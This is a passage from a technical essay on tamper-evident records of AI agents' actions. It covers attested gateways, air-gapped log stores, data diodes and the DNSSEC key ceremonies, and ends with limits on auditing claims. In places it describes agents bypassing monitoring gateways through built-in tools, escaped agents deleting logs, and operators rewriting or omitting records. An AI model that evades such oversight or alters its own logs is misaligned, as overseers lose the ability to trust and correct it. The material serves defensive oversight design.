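With ten copies, it falls to about 0.06%. The intruder can still delete recent records before the next audit, but the deletion will be detected. Custos also receives its records from Linux's ordinary audit program, so the queue in front of the TEE remains exposed.

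### Append-only memory

An intruder may restart a TEE with an old copy of its saved data, which would make it lose recent records. A hardware counter can reveal this, but Paccagnella and colleagues note that the counters in Intel's TEE wear out after about a million updates. At 40 tool calls a minute, a counter that advanced with every call would last about 17 days. Custos therefore advances its counter only when the logger starts.

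Attested append-only memory (A2M) enforces the append-only rule in a small trusted component. The machine can use the component to add a value at the next position or to sign a statement of what a given position holds. Once position 4 holds the hash of the failed result, the component won't sign a different value for that position, so the machine cannot show the board one version and the regulator another.

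Chun and colleagues designed A2M for services that run on several machines and must keep working when some of them send false information. Zhang reports that A2M lets such a service tolerate faults in up to half of its machines instead of a third, with about 4% overhead. With seven machines, the service could tolerate three faulty ones instead of two. A2M achieves this by preventing a faulty machine from sending different accounts to different peers. It cannot prevent the machine from adding a false value or omitting the event.

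### Checking which recorder is running

An outsider who receives a signed log needs some assurance that the signing key belongs to the recorder it expects. *Remote attestation* provides this with a signed measurement of the code:

1. When the TEE starts, the hardware or its trusted firmware computes a hash of the recorder's code and settings, M = H(code ‖ settings).
2. The recorder generates a key pair and keeps the private key inside the TEE.
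3. The outsider sends a random number c.
4. The hardware signs the measurement, the random number and a hash of the recorder's public key pk, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for: σ = Sign(sk_hw, M ‖ c ‖ H(pk)).
5. The outsider verifies the signature, checks c, and compares M with the value for the version it expects.

The random number shows that the statement is fresh. The hash of pk ties the log to the measured code. Without the hash, an operator could present a genuine attestation from an honest recorder alongside a log from a different program.

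The value M is useful only if the outsider knows which code it represents. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes an open-source wrapper around a developer's private agent. The wrapper handles the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. It also attaches an attestation to each response, covering a hash of the input and the response. A user can check the wrapper without seeing the agent inside it.

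The IETF published a general architecture for attestation (RFC 9334) in 2023 and a token format (RFC 9711) in 2025. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) applies them to records of agents' actions. A separate security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, can also attest to what a machine loaded at startup, but Paccagnella and colleagues ruled it out for logging because it is too slow.

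Attestation identifies the code that the TEE loaded but does not show that the code is free of flaws. If an intruder later exploits a bug in the recorder, M stays the same. The outsider also has to trust the manufacturer's signing keys.

### Routing every tool call through an attested gateway

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues advise operators to send consequential actions through a component that the agent does not control and that writes its own record. Airlock is a recent design of this kind with attestation. It runs the agent and a gateway in separate virtual machines, each in its own TEE. The agent can reach its files and network connections only through the gateway, which checks each request against a policy and records it. The threat model assumes that the agent may completely control its own virtual machine and that the host computer may help it.

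The gateway chains its records and anchors them in Azure Confidential Ledger, an append-only service outside the machine. The first record is the attestation, so a checker can link the log to the gateway's code. A new encrypted web connection cannot open until its record is in the ledger, because nobody can undo a connection. The gateway sends records of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and address lookups in batches, every two seconds by default. If nothing happens, it still sends a record every ten seconds, so that a checker can tell an idle agent from a stopped recorder.

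Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 agent tasks six times each. Waiting for the ledger added an average of 259 milliseconds per connection. The average task took 85.7 seconds without Airlock, 91.4 with Airlock, and 95.0 with both Airlock and the ledger. No commercial processor had the necessary Arm features yet, so they used a development board that imitates those features. Times on processors that have them will differ.

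| System | Attacker | Exposure window | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custos (2020) | Intruder who takes over one or more machines | Changes: until the TEE hashes the record. Deletions: until the next audit | 2–7% slower |
| HardLog (2022) | Remote intruder who takes over the operating system | None for program starts and privilege changes, 15 ms for other events | 6.3% slower |
| Nitro (2025) | Intruder who takes over the operating system | Changes: almost none. Deletions: until the next transfer to a trusted machine | Up to 2.2% of records lost under stress |
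| Airlock (2026) | Agent that controls its virtual machine from the start, with help from the host | None for new encrypted web connections, a few seconds for other events | 11% slower, including 4% for the ledger |

An attestation of the gateway does not prove that every action went through it. Kodathala tested a gateway with two agent systems whose built-in shell, file and web tools were still switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never called the gateway. *Governed MCP* (2026) originally claimed that its gateway covered all 123 paths from agent to system. Its author withdrew the claim after a new test found 59 paths, of which the gateway covered 43.

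*ZeroGate* (2026) lists routes around the gateway that operators may overlook, including retries, background processes, other credentials and direct calls to a service. It recommends trying to reach the service directly with the agent's own credentials, then stopping the gateway and checking that no protected action can still go ahead. *Grimlock* (2026) uses the kernel to redirect all of an agent's traffic to a gateway in a separate TEE. Airlock gives the agent fake credentials and keeps the real ones in the gateway, so an agent that found another way onto the network still could not log in to the user's accounts.

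The tool an agent connects to may not be genuine either. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, reports tests in which impersonating a tool server was trivial without attestation. It also describes Omega, a system that applies attestation checks to the channels between agents and their tools.

Even a complete gateway log may not contain the fact in dispute. Airlock's ledger records where a connection goes but not the content sent over it. For the disputed email of 6 March, it could show that the agent connected to a mail service, but not that the message went to a press address. The attestation also would not reveal a second copy of the agent that the operator ran elsewhere, with its own credentials and no gateway.

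## Air gaps and one-way links: how records reach an isolated store

The log servers, witnesses and ledgers described so far receive records over a network, and an intruder may be able to attack them over the same network. An operator can instead keep a copy of its records on a machine with no network connection, a separation engineers call an *air gap*. But a log store is useful only if new records keep arriving, so data has to cross the gap regularly.

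### What counts as an air gap

The security company ESET (2021) defines an air-gapped network as one physically isolated from any other network. Many products and plans use the term more loosely.

| Arrangement | What separates the store from other systems | How a remote intruder might still reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | No network connection of any kind | Through something a person brings in |
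| Data diode | Hardware that passes data in one direction only, here into the store | By sending harmful data, without seeing any reply |
| Separate network | Its own cables and switches, with at least one controlled connection | Through the connecting machine or an administrator's laptop |
| Firewalled segment | Software rules about which traffic may pass | Through permitted traffic or a flaw in the firewall |
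| Software sandbox | The operating system or virtualization software of a shared computer | Through a flaw in that software |

A firewall is a computer that runs software. An attacker who finds a flaw in it can take it over and change its rules (Story and den Besten, 2026, *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*).

Even plans meant to stop the most capable attackers use the term loosely. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "air-gapped" network for AI developers that may span several sites joined by encrypted links. Within it, "air-gapped subnetworks" hold the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but still exchange code and requests with the rest of the network through controlled interfaces. The design may be sound, but neither the network nor its subnetworks are air-gapped in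 ESET's sense. The draft leaves open whether anyone can secure the long-distance links against a hostile state.

A truly air-gapped store has no cable, radio link or shared service connecting it to anything else, so an outsider who hears that a log is air-gapped should ask for a list of all such connections.

### What isolation prevents

Isolation mainly prevents people from altering stored records remotely. Suppose the developer copies the finished evaluation log to an isolated machine at 11:20, and an intruder takes over the harness at noon with every administrator's password. The intruder can rewrite the harness's copy but cannot send a command to the isolated machine. Neither can an AI agent that escapes its sandbox, or a manager who closes the company's cloud account. In each case, the developer can recover the original entries from the isolated copy.

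Two old models of computer security describe the protection more precisely. According to the Biba model, less trustworthy systems cannot compromise a system that cannot receive information from them. The Bell–LaPadula model, which concerns secrecy, implies that a system's secrets are safe even after a break-in if information cannot leave the system.

A log store cannot meet Biba's condition because it must receive records from machines that might be compromised. A one-way link into the store meets the Bell–LaPadula condition instead, which guarantees that the records stay secret but not that they stay unchanged. Their integrity depends on the receiving software, which should only add new records. The link still makes an attack harder, because someone who sends harmful data gets no reply and cannot tell whether the attack worked.

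### Carrying records on removable media

The simplest way to get records into an isolated store is to carry them there on a USB drive or a disc. The US standards agency's guide to portable media in industrial systems, *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (NIST, 2025), mentions updating firmware and retrieving logs as common reasons to move data this way. Applied to a log store, its advice gives roughly this procedure:

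1. **Export.** An authorised member of staff copies the new records to a drive that the organisation owns and has labelled for this purpose, and computes a hash of the files.
2. **Scanning.** A separate computer with up-to-date malware detection checks the drive.
3. **Transfer.** Someone carries the drive in a locked container, or encrypts it first. A register shows who used which drive, and when.
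4. **Import.** Staff write-protect the drive and connect it to the store, which has automatic program start switched off. They recompute the hash, check that the first new entry continues the stored hash chain, and copy the files.
5. **Clean-up.** Staff scan the drive again and reformat it before using it elsewhere.

The hash should travel separately, for example on paper, so that nobody can replace it along with the files.

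The main cost of this method is delay. If a system writes one event per second and staff carry the records over once a day, the number waiting on the exposed machine just before each export is

1 × 60 × 60 × 24 = 86,400

Suppose a system writes one record a second and staff carry the records to the isolated store on a drive once a day. Up to 86,400 records are then waiting before each trip, and an intruder can alter or delete any of them. If scanning and carrying the drive take another two hours, the store is missing up to 93,600 records just before the import, although most of them are on the drive by then. Hourly trips would cut the number waiting to 3,600, but staff would have to make 24 trips a day, and each trip is another chance to bring in malware. Sending a log head to an outside witness every minute takes less work. An intruder could then change at most 60 records without detection,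 but could still destroy the whole day's entries.

### How a data diode works

A data diode removes most of this delay. A fibre-optic link normally has one path for light in each direction, and a diode keeps only the path towards the store. Some commercial diodes cost over $100,000, but Story and den Besten built one for about $70 from a splitter and two converters, which turn network signals into light. The sending converter will not transmit unless it detects an incoming signal, so the splitter sends its light back to it as well as to the receiving converter. They covered the receiving converter's transmitter with electrical tape. No software on either computer can send data back through this link, because it has no physical return path.

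Many industrial operators use diodes to send data out of a protected system. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes a link that lets a control system send readings to a less secure network but receive nothing from it. A log store uses a diode in the opposite direction, to let records in and nothing out. The security manual of New Zealand's intelligence agency, the GCSB, notes that a diode requires separate paths for incoming and outgoing data, so evidence has to leave the store by a different path.

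Most network software relies on replies. When a program sends a file, the receiving computer normally confirms each piece, and the sender repeats any unconfirmed piece. A diode blocks these confirmations. It also prevents the automatic exchange in which computers find each other's hardware addresses from working, so Story and den Besten had to enter the receiver's address by hand.

Because a data diode carries no replies, some products place a small server on the sending side that answers in place of the real destination. The confirmation the harness receives shows only that the record reached the near side of the diode, so an operator that then deletes its local copy may lose the record. The gateway in *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* passes no message back from the server on the far side.

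### Coping with lost data

Designers of a one-way link have to assume that some data will be lost, because the sender gets no replies. In Story and den Besten's tests of a minimal transfer program on Linux, 99.99% of losses occurred because the receiving program read incoming data too slowly and its buffer overflowed. Slowing the sender did not always help. When the receiving program used a single thread for reading and writing, only 32.62% of transfers succeeded at 500 megabits per second, compared with 99.61% at full speed.

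Their own program, pydiode, divides the data into numbered packets and sends them in groups, normally of 100, with each group sent twice. Suppose a group has only three packets, A, B and C, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The sender transmits

A B C A B C

If packets 1 and 2 are lost, the receiver can see the gap in the numbering and takes them from the second copy. Sending each packet twice in a row, as A A B B C C, would be less safe, because losses usually come in clusters and losing two neighbouring packets could remove both copies of A. With groups of 100, the two copies of a packet are 100 places apart, so a cluster of up to 100 lost packets cannot remove both. At the end, pydiode sends a SHA-256 hash of all the data, which the receiver compares with its own hash of the data it received.

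*Error correction* can achieve this with less extra data. In the simplest version, the sender adds a packet P that combines the other three bit by bit:

P = A ⊕ B ⊕ C

If B is lost, the receiver computes B = A ⊕ C ⊕ P. This repairs one loss in each group. More elaborate codes add several correction packets and can repair one loss for each.

Story and den Besten sent one gigabit of random data (125 megabytes) through their diode 10,000 times with each setting. These are some of the results on Linux:

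| Program and setting | Successful transfers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| netcat, no protection | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
| UDPcast, no correction, no speed limit | 78.79% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast, 32 correction packets per 128 data packets, 750 Mbit/s | 100% | 3.98 s |
| lidi, 2% correction data (its default) | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi, 50% correction data | 100% | 1.61 s |
| pydiode, each group sent once, no speed limit | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
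| pydiode, each group sent twice, no speed limit | 100% | 2.35 s |

After 10,000 successful transfers in a row, the true failure rate could still be up to about three in 10,000. An operator that sent a batch of records every minute would make about 10,000 transfers a week, so it should still plan for occasional failures. Log batches are usually much smaller than a gigabit, however, which probably makes failures rarer.

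When a transfer fails, the sender is not notified. Lidi's receiving program kept waiting after each failed transfer until the researchers' script stopped it after 60 seconds. A log store therefore needs an alarm that goes off when record numbers are missing or records unexpectedly stop arriving, and someone nearby to notice it. The operator also has to keep its own copy of the records until a person confirms that the store is complete, or resend recent records on a fixed schedule. With a working diode, a record waits on the exposed machine for seconds instead of up to a day.

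### False records and Stuxnet

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) against treating the link between two networks as a single appliance that eliminates risk. For a log store, the most basic remaining risk is false input, because an isolated machine, like locked storage, preserves false records along with true ones.

The malware Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is a well-documented example of false data inside an isolated facility. Its designers meant it to damage centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), someone had to install the early version physically, probably through an engineer's portable computer or a USB stick.

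Once its attack began, that version recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it raised the pressure in the centrifuges. Operators and automatic alarms saw normal values. The better-known later version, which changed the centrifuges' speed, did not replay readings, but any screen showing the speed would have displayed the last value from before the attack. In either case, a log that took its data from the infected controllers would have stored false readings. An independent sensor could have revealed that they were false, and Langner suggests that staff could have heard the later attack without their ear protection.

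### Malware on USB drives

Attackers have crossed air gaps many times since. ESET reviewed all 17 sets of malware then publicly known to target isolated networks and found that every one used USB drives. About half could only carry data out, while the rest could also bring commands in. In some cases, the evidence suggested that someone on site had helped. Detection was slow, partly because isolated machines do not send security companies the reports that usually reveal new malware.

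ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes an espionage group that used such tools against a South Asian embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019, and a different set against a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. In the embassy attack, a USB drive that staff moved between connected and isolated computers became a two-way link, carrying information about the isolated machine out to the attackers and programs back in. After the first infection, the attackers needed only for staff to keep moving the drive between computers as usual.

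Attackers still use removable media to target air-gapped networks. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributes to a group backed by North Korea. The malware used removable media to pass commands and stolen data between connected and isolated systems, and to spread to other machines. Park analyses the tools but does not identify a particular isolated network that they reached.

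These attackers were after secrets, and none of the reports describes anyone rewriting a log. But malware that can run any program on an isolated machine could also change its files. An operator can make this harder by using a new write-once disc for each delivery and never taking a disc out of the store. Attackers then receive no data back, so they cannot adjust their plans. This would not stop malware that acts on instructions written in advance, as Stuxnet did.

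Researchers have also shown that malware can leak data from isolated machines through physical signals, such as electromagnetic emissions. ESET found no confirmed use of such channels in a real attack. *Mind The Gap* (2024) places their use after the break-in, when malware already inside the network sends out the data it has collected. These channels mainly threaten secrecy and do not give a remote attacker a way to rewrite a log.

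### Updates, spare parts, people and shared services

Besides records, an isolated store needs software updates and, eventually, replacement disks. *Mind The Gap* lists insiders, contaminated software and attacks on suppliers among the ways into isolated networks. Refusing all updates would leave known flaws in the import program, which handles files from untrusted machines. Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. These inspections are reasonable for a data centre that holds valuable models, but few operators would do them for a log server.

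Someone with physical access can bypass the air gap. They may be able to remove a disk, connect a laptop or restart the machine with different software. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two authorised people to be present at all times in areas that hold protected systems. This prevents one person from acting alone, but two people could still collude.

A shared service can also connect systems that look separate on a diagram. If the isolated store gets its time, user accounts or software packages from a server that other machines use, that server is a path between them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from each other shared a package repository. Operators may also add a second connection for convenience. Story and den Besten connected their two test computers with an ordinary network cable as well as the diode, so that one could control the other during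 the experiments. The cable was harmless in a laboratory, but in a real log store it would make the diode pointless by giving data a way around it.

### Isolation in AI developers' security plans

Security plans for AI developers focus on preventing theft of model weights. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants developers to be able to withstand attacks from the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It acknowledges contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI but does not claim that they endorse everything in it.

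Its strongest measure is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the subnetworks that hold the weights. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one megabit per second. Stealing them through that connection would take

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^6 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds

or about 93 days. A limit of this kind does almost nothing for a log. A command to delete a file may be only 500 bytes long, which would take four milliseconds at the same speed, and the limit applies to data going out, whereas the command would be coming in.

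*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a different form of isolation, in which a hardware module stores the model weights and does all computation with them inside a tamper-resistant boundary. Other systems could reach the module only through a minimal interface. According to the paper, existing trusted execution environments were not built to withstand sustained attacks from highly capable adversaries, which is also a reason for caution about the attested recorders in the previous section. The module is called "tamper-proof" in the proposal's heading but is described only as tamper-resistant in the text below it.

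Some of the SL5 draft's measures would suit a log store better. The draft requires developers to hold all outside data in a physically separate staging area until the data passes automated screening, with human review of suspicious items. The screening covers both ordinary malware and text designed to manipulate AI models. Agent transcripts may contain such text, so an operator that uses a language model to search its isolated records should screen those records too. The draft describes current screening methods as inadequate against sophisticated attackers. It also calls for tamper-evident logging when developers verify which code their AI chips are running.

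Where the log is kept matters more than any of these measures. In the SL5 design, AI models write and run research experiments within the air-gapped network. If the developer keeps its safety records on an ordinary server on that network, outsiders cannot reach them over the internet, but the models whose actions are recorded might be able to. The draft recognises misaligned models as a kind of insider threat but leaves measures specific to them for later versions.

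A developer could solve this by putting a second boundary around the log store, such as a data diode from the research network into a room with its own administrators. Government agencies already use similar arrangements. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) says one typical use of links between networks is to collect data from several environments with different classifications in a central audit or monitoring system, and it lists data diodes among the usual components.

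## Checking a log that is cut off from the outside

An air gap keeps remote intruders away from a log, but it also keeps out the witnesses who would notice if the operator rewrote it. Suppose an isolated store holds the evaluation log and no log head has ever left the room. An administrator with access changes entry 4 to "passed", adjusts entry 7, and recomputes every hash and signature. When a regulator visits a month later, the log passes every check. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that an auditor can detect a recalculated tree only by comparing it with a head from before the change. Someone outside the operator's control therefore has to hold an earlier head.

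### Getting a log head out

A SHA-256 hash is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, so a person can carry a log head out on a slip of paper, along with the number of entries and the date. The store prints the head or shows it on a screen. A photograph of the screen also works. PCH's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2018), written for a secure room where staff handle cryptographic keys, has staff collect participants' phones and computers at the door but permits cameras. A USB drive is a worse choice because someone has to plug it into the store.

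A second data diode, pointing outwards, can send heads automatically. Combined with the store's existing inbound path for records, however, it gives malware a two-way channel, with commands arriving among the records and stolen data leaving among the heads. The operator can limit the leak by letting out only one fixed-length message an hour. If each message is a 32-byte hash, the total is 768 bytes a day. Malware could still disguise data as hashes, which look random, but the recipient would find at the next inspection that they did not match the log.

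Visitors can also act as witnesses. A visitor arrives with the head from the previous visit, and the store prints its current head and a consistency proof as a barcode. For a log of five million entries, the proof is about 23 hashes, or 736 bytes. The visitor scans the barcode, checks the proof on a separate device, and signs and publishes the new head after leaving. The signature never has to go back into the store. Without publication, the operator could keep two stores and show them to different visitors.

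### A digest taken at entry 5

Suppose an outside auditor copies the hash Y_5 at 09:30, just after the harness writes entry 5, and takes the copy away. Later the auditor gets the log, recomputes the chain over the first five entries and compares the result with the copy.

| Change | Does the digest expose it? |
|---|---|
| At noon, entry 4 becomes "passed" | Yes |
| At noon, someone swaps entries 2 and 3 | Yes |
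| At noon, someone deletes entries 4 to 8 | Yes, because fewer than five entries remain |
| At noon, someone deletes entries 6 to 8 | No |
| At noon, entry 7 becomes "five of five tasks passed" | No, although it now contradicts entry 4 |
| At 11:15, a script writes a false approval as entry 8 | No |
| At 09:25, before the auditor copies the hash, entry 4 becomes "passed" | No, and the digest now supports the false version |

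A second digest taken at 11:20 would protect entries 6 to 8 from later changes, but it would also commit to the false approval.

### How often the digests leave

If a group of agents makes 40 tool calls a minute, the store receives 57,600 records a day. The table shows how many of these an administrator could rewrite just before the next digest leaves, and for how long they could change entry 4, written at 09:21 on Tuesday 1 December 2026.

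| Digests leave | Most calls at risk | Entry 4 stays open for | Deliveries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly, on Fridays at 18:00 | 403,200 | 3 days, 8 hours and 39 minutes | 52 |
| Daily, at 18:00 | 57,600 | 8 hours and 39 minutes | 365 |
| Hourly, on the hour | 2,400 | 39 minutes | 8,760 |

With a daily or weekly digest, the evaluation is over before any digest leaves the isolated system. The developer would know the result and have time to alter the log to improve it. Few operators would send someone out with a digest on paper every hour, so hourly digests need an outbound data link.

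The period of risk ends when the digest leaves the operator's control, which may be well after the store prints it. If the paper spends two days in an employee's desk, another 115,200 calls are at risk. Once records have crossed the gap, only people who can reach the store, or malware already inside it, can exploit this delay. A remote intruder can target only records that have yet to cross.

### The DNSSEC root key ceremonies

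The best-known attempt to let outsiders check an isolated machine protects a cryptographic key for the internet's address system. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and its security extension, DNSSEC, lets software check signatures on the answers. Those signatures depend on a chain of keys that starts with one root key. IANA, which coordinates internet names and numbers as part of the non-profit ICANN's work, uses the private half of that key only at formal ceremonies, normally four a year. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) sets out the procedure:

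1. Verisign, the company that maintains the root of the DNS, sends IANA the keys it needs signed. IANA confirms the hash of the request with Verisign by another route, such as a phone call, and staff carry the file to the signing computer on removable media. That computer has no network connection.
2. An administrator and an internal witness open the safe room, and two safe controllers open the safes.
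3. Three of seven "crypto officers" unlock the boxes that hold the credentials for the signing device. The officers come from organisations unconnected with IANA, ICANN or Verisign.
4. The device signs the keys for the coming quarter, and IANA returns the result to Verisign.

In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a crypto officer describes checking the seals and serial numbers on the equipment bags and watching staff follow a script step by step. ICANN also streams the ceremony live and publishes the evidence afterwards. For the ceremony of 12 November 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the signing logs, and the signing computer's system software with its SHA-256 hash.

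Outsiders have used this evidence. At the 25th ceremony, in 2016, staff discarded two copies of an old system disc. A witness writing for the Internet Society took one home and found that its hash matched the one recorded at the seventh ceremony. This is an example of the hand-carried digest in practice. If someone had substituted that disc during the intervening 18 ceremonies, its hash would not have matched the earlier record.

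The ceremonies give good evidence of what happened in the room but weaker evidence about the months in between, when outsiders depend on seals, safes and IANA's own access logs. IANA calculates that, if 5% of its trusted people were dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to misuse the equipment would be under one in a million. This figure seems to treat each person's honesty as independent, which is doubtful for staff who share an employer. IANA also pays an accounting firm to audit the operation every year, and IANA (2026) reports a sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions.

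### Why quarterly ceremonies don't suit agent logs

Each ceremony needs at least seven people, several of whom may have to travel. The November ceremony was scheduled for four and a half hours, with the next day in reserve. ICANN also pays for two secure sites, both in the United States. The crypto officer in APNIC's article worries that the US government could keep foreign officers away. NLnet Labs' *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* warns that public scrutiny makes a ceremony much harder to design and carry out, and advises planning for a time when witnesses cannot attend.

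Four outside representatives sent their keys to ICANN's staff, who were to stand in for them during the pandemic at the ceremony planned for 23 April 2020, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The staff who ran the equipment would therefore also hold the keys meant to restrain them. Domain Incite (2020) reported that ICANN planned to sign nine months' worth of keys at once to postpone the next trip.

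IANA can sign in advance because it knows what the root key will have to sign. It divides each quarter into nine slots of about ten days and prepares a signed set of keys for each. But nobody can record an agent's actions in advance. If the log head in the earlier example were taken outside only once every 90 days, up to 5.2 million calls would be at risk.

A ceremony makes more sense for a rare decision that people can schedule, such as approving a model's release. An outside witness could watch the reviewer approve the release in entry 8 and take away a copy of the log head. This would be much stronger evidence of approval than an entry written by a script, though the witness still would not know whether the tests behind the approval were sound.

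### What goes wrong in a closed room

Connected servers correct their clocks, download updates and report failed disks automatically. In an isolated store, people have to do these tasks or bring in what the tasks require, and they may not notice a skipped one for months.

| Problem | Check that finds it |
|---|---|
| The clock drifts | Compare it with a trusted clock at each visit, and record the difference before correcting it |
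| Software flaws go unpatched | Compare installed versions with a current list of known flaws, and check when support for the hardware ends |
| Staff put off verification | Require a signed result, with the date of the last full check, to reach an outsider by a deadline |
| Disks or discs fail | Read every file on both copies, recompute the hashes, and practise restoring the log |
| Records stop arriving | Compare the store's entry count with the sender's, and check that each batch continues the last one |

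A clock that gains 20 microseconds every second gains about 1.7 seconds a day. After 105 days it would be more than three minutes fast, exceeding the largest error IANA allows in ceremony timestamps. IANA's administrator sets the signing computer's clock by hand before each ceremony. For a log store, it is important to record the clock's error before correcting it, because an investigator may need to compare the store's arrival times with another machine's records. A three-minute error could make a release seem to come before its approval.

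IANA installs critical software updates on the signing computer only after testing them and checking their origin. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* recounts that IANA made a root key in 2023 but retired it before putting it into service, because the offline devices that held it had reached the end of their support. Its replacement took over on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that the change went to plan, although ICANN was still assessing reports of effects on some systems.

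Full verification is easy to postpone because it is slow and usually finds nothing. Reading a ten-terabyte copy at 150 megabytes a second takes about 18.5 hours, and staff have to read every copy. A disk can fail unnoticed before the next check. IANA acknowledges that staff might likewise discover the permanent loss of the root key only at the ceremony where they need it. Its schedule leaves at least 33 days of usable signatures at that point to give them time to respond. In February 2020, IANA had to postpone a ceremony because maintenance staff found a faulty safe mechanism only the day before, according to its *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020).

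To guard against gaps, a log store could copy a rule from IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Audit Logging Procedure* (2025), which requires each bundle of audit records to start where the previous one ended. At least two people from different roles review the bundle together, and staff seal the original and a duplicate in separate places. They also review the door system's event log after each ceremony to confirm that it still works. An isolated store could go further by sending out its entry count with every head. At a steady 40 calls a minute, the count should rise by 403,200 between weekly heads. If the count has not changed, the recipient knows that something has stopped. Real agents work in bursts, so the sender's own count is a better comparison than a fixed rate.

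### Isolation or witnesses

The main reason to isolate a log is that its entries can survive a network attack. An intruder who takes over a connected log server may delete every entry, and witnesses who hold only hashes cannot restore them. Isolation also protects confidential transcripts, and the operator does not have to find every flaw in its network software before an attacker does.

Outsiders can check a connected log often and easily. A witness can receive a head every minute, notice when one fails to arrive, and refuse a rewritten history without anyone travelling. The operator of an isolated store has more time to change the record between checks, and fewer people can see it happen.

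| Threat | Isolated store, with a digest out each week | Connected log with independent witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| A remote intruder or an escaped agent deletes the log | Better: entries already in the store survive | Witnesses can show the loss but not repair it |
| An intruder wants to read the transcripts | Better: no network route to the store | The log server remains a target |
| The operator rewrites the log | Up to a week of records at risk | Better: minutes or less at risk |
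| The operator shows two versions | Recipients must compare their digests | Better, if enough witnesses are honest |
| Recording stops | May go unnoticed until the next digest or visit | Better: a missing head raises the alarm |
| The harness writes a false entry | No protection | No protection |

A regulator who distrusts the developer should therefore care more about witnesses than about an air gap. The case for isolating a copy is stronger when the developer is worried about ransomware or its own agents.

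An operator can get most of the benefits of both isolation and outside witnesses, because the log head doesn't have to come from the isolated store. The harness is usually on a network already, so it can send a head to outside witnesses every minute and pass the entries through a diode into the store. An inspector visits from time to time, recomputes the head from the stored entries and compares it with the one the witnesses hold for the same number of entries. If they differ, either the store's copy has changed or the harness sent the two places different histories, and the inspector will need other records to find out which. Without these visits, a rewritten log could go undetected in the store for years, even though the witnesses hold the hashes that would expose it.

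## What an intact log can leave out

If an inspector recomputes a log head and it matches the copy that the witnesses hold, nobody has changed the entries since the head left the operator's control. But the log may still lack an entry for something that happened. Financial auditors look for missing entries by starting with evidence from outside the company's books, such as a confirmation from a customer or bank, and checking whether the books contain a matching entry. Zhao and colleagues apply the same idea to AI agents.

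### Three possible verdicts

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues ask what it takes to check a claim, such as the claim that all of an agent's external emails with attachments in March complied with a particular policy. Before anyone reads the records, the parties have to agree on the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

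The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that an action it covers broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action it covers, and each of those actions complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to name the record that would have settled it.

Even if a log has an entry for every action, a missing field can make a claim impossible to settle. A log that lists all emails without their recipients cannot show whether a rule about external recipients was followed. Nian and colleagues therefore measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the log separately from the share of necessary fields that each entry contains. They also point out that if a log contains no approval step, a reader may be unable to tell whether the step never took place or the software failed to record it. Their measures do not resolve this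 ambiguity.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao and colleagues prove their main result in a simple model where, as in the email case, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its own records but never invents them. The audited party does not control independent writers, such as the mail gateway, which accurately record whatever passes through them. A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

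Suppose the policy requires a grant for every email. Emails a and b have grants, and email c does not.

| | Emails the agent sent | Agent's log | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | a, b | a, b | Yes |
| History 2 | a, b, c | a, b | No |

A rule that reads only the agent's log receives the same input in both histories, so it must return the same verdict. Since "supported" would be wrong in history 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1, a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

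Cryptography does not change this, because any hash chain, signature or witness cosignature covers the same two entries in both histories. Zhao and colleagues state the general result that if a violation could always have happened without changing the independent records, no sound rule can return "supported", even if outsiders hold checkpoints of everything the audited party wrote.

The same argument applies to the eight-entry evaluation log. Suppose the developer ran the five tasks at 07:00, saw two failures and kept no record, then ran them again at 09:00 and sent a log head to a witness after every entry. The witness would receive the same heads as if the 09:00 run had been the only one. To find out about the earlier run, an outsider would need a record from someone else, such as a cloud company's bill for the computing time.

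A claim needs an independent record to support it, but that record may not be enough. A gateway's log shows that every email complied only if no email could have bypassed the gateway. The model also assumes that independent writers make no mistakes, but real gateways sometimes make them.

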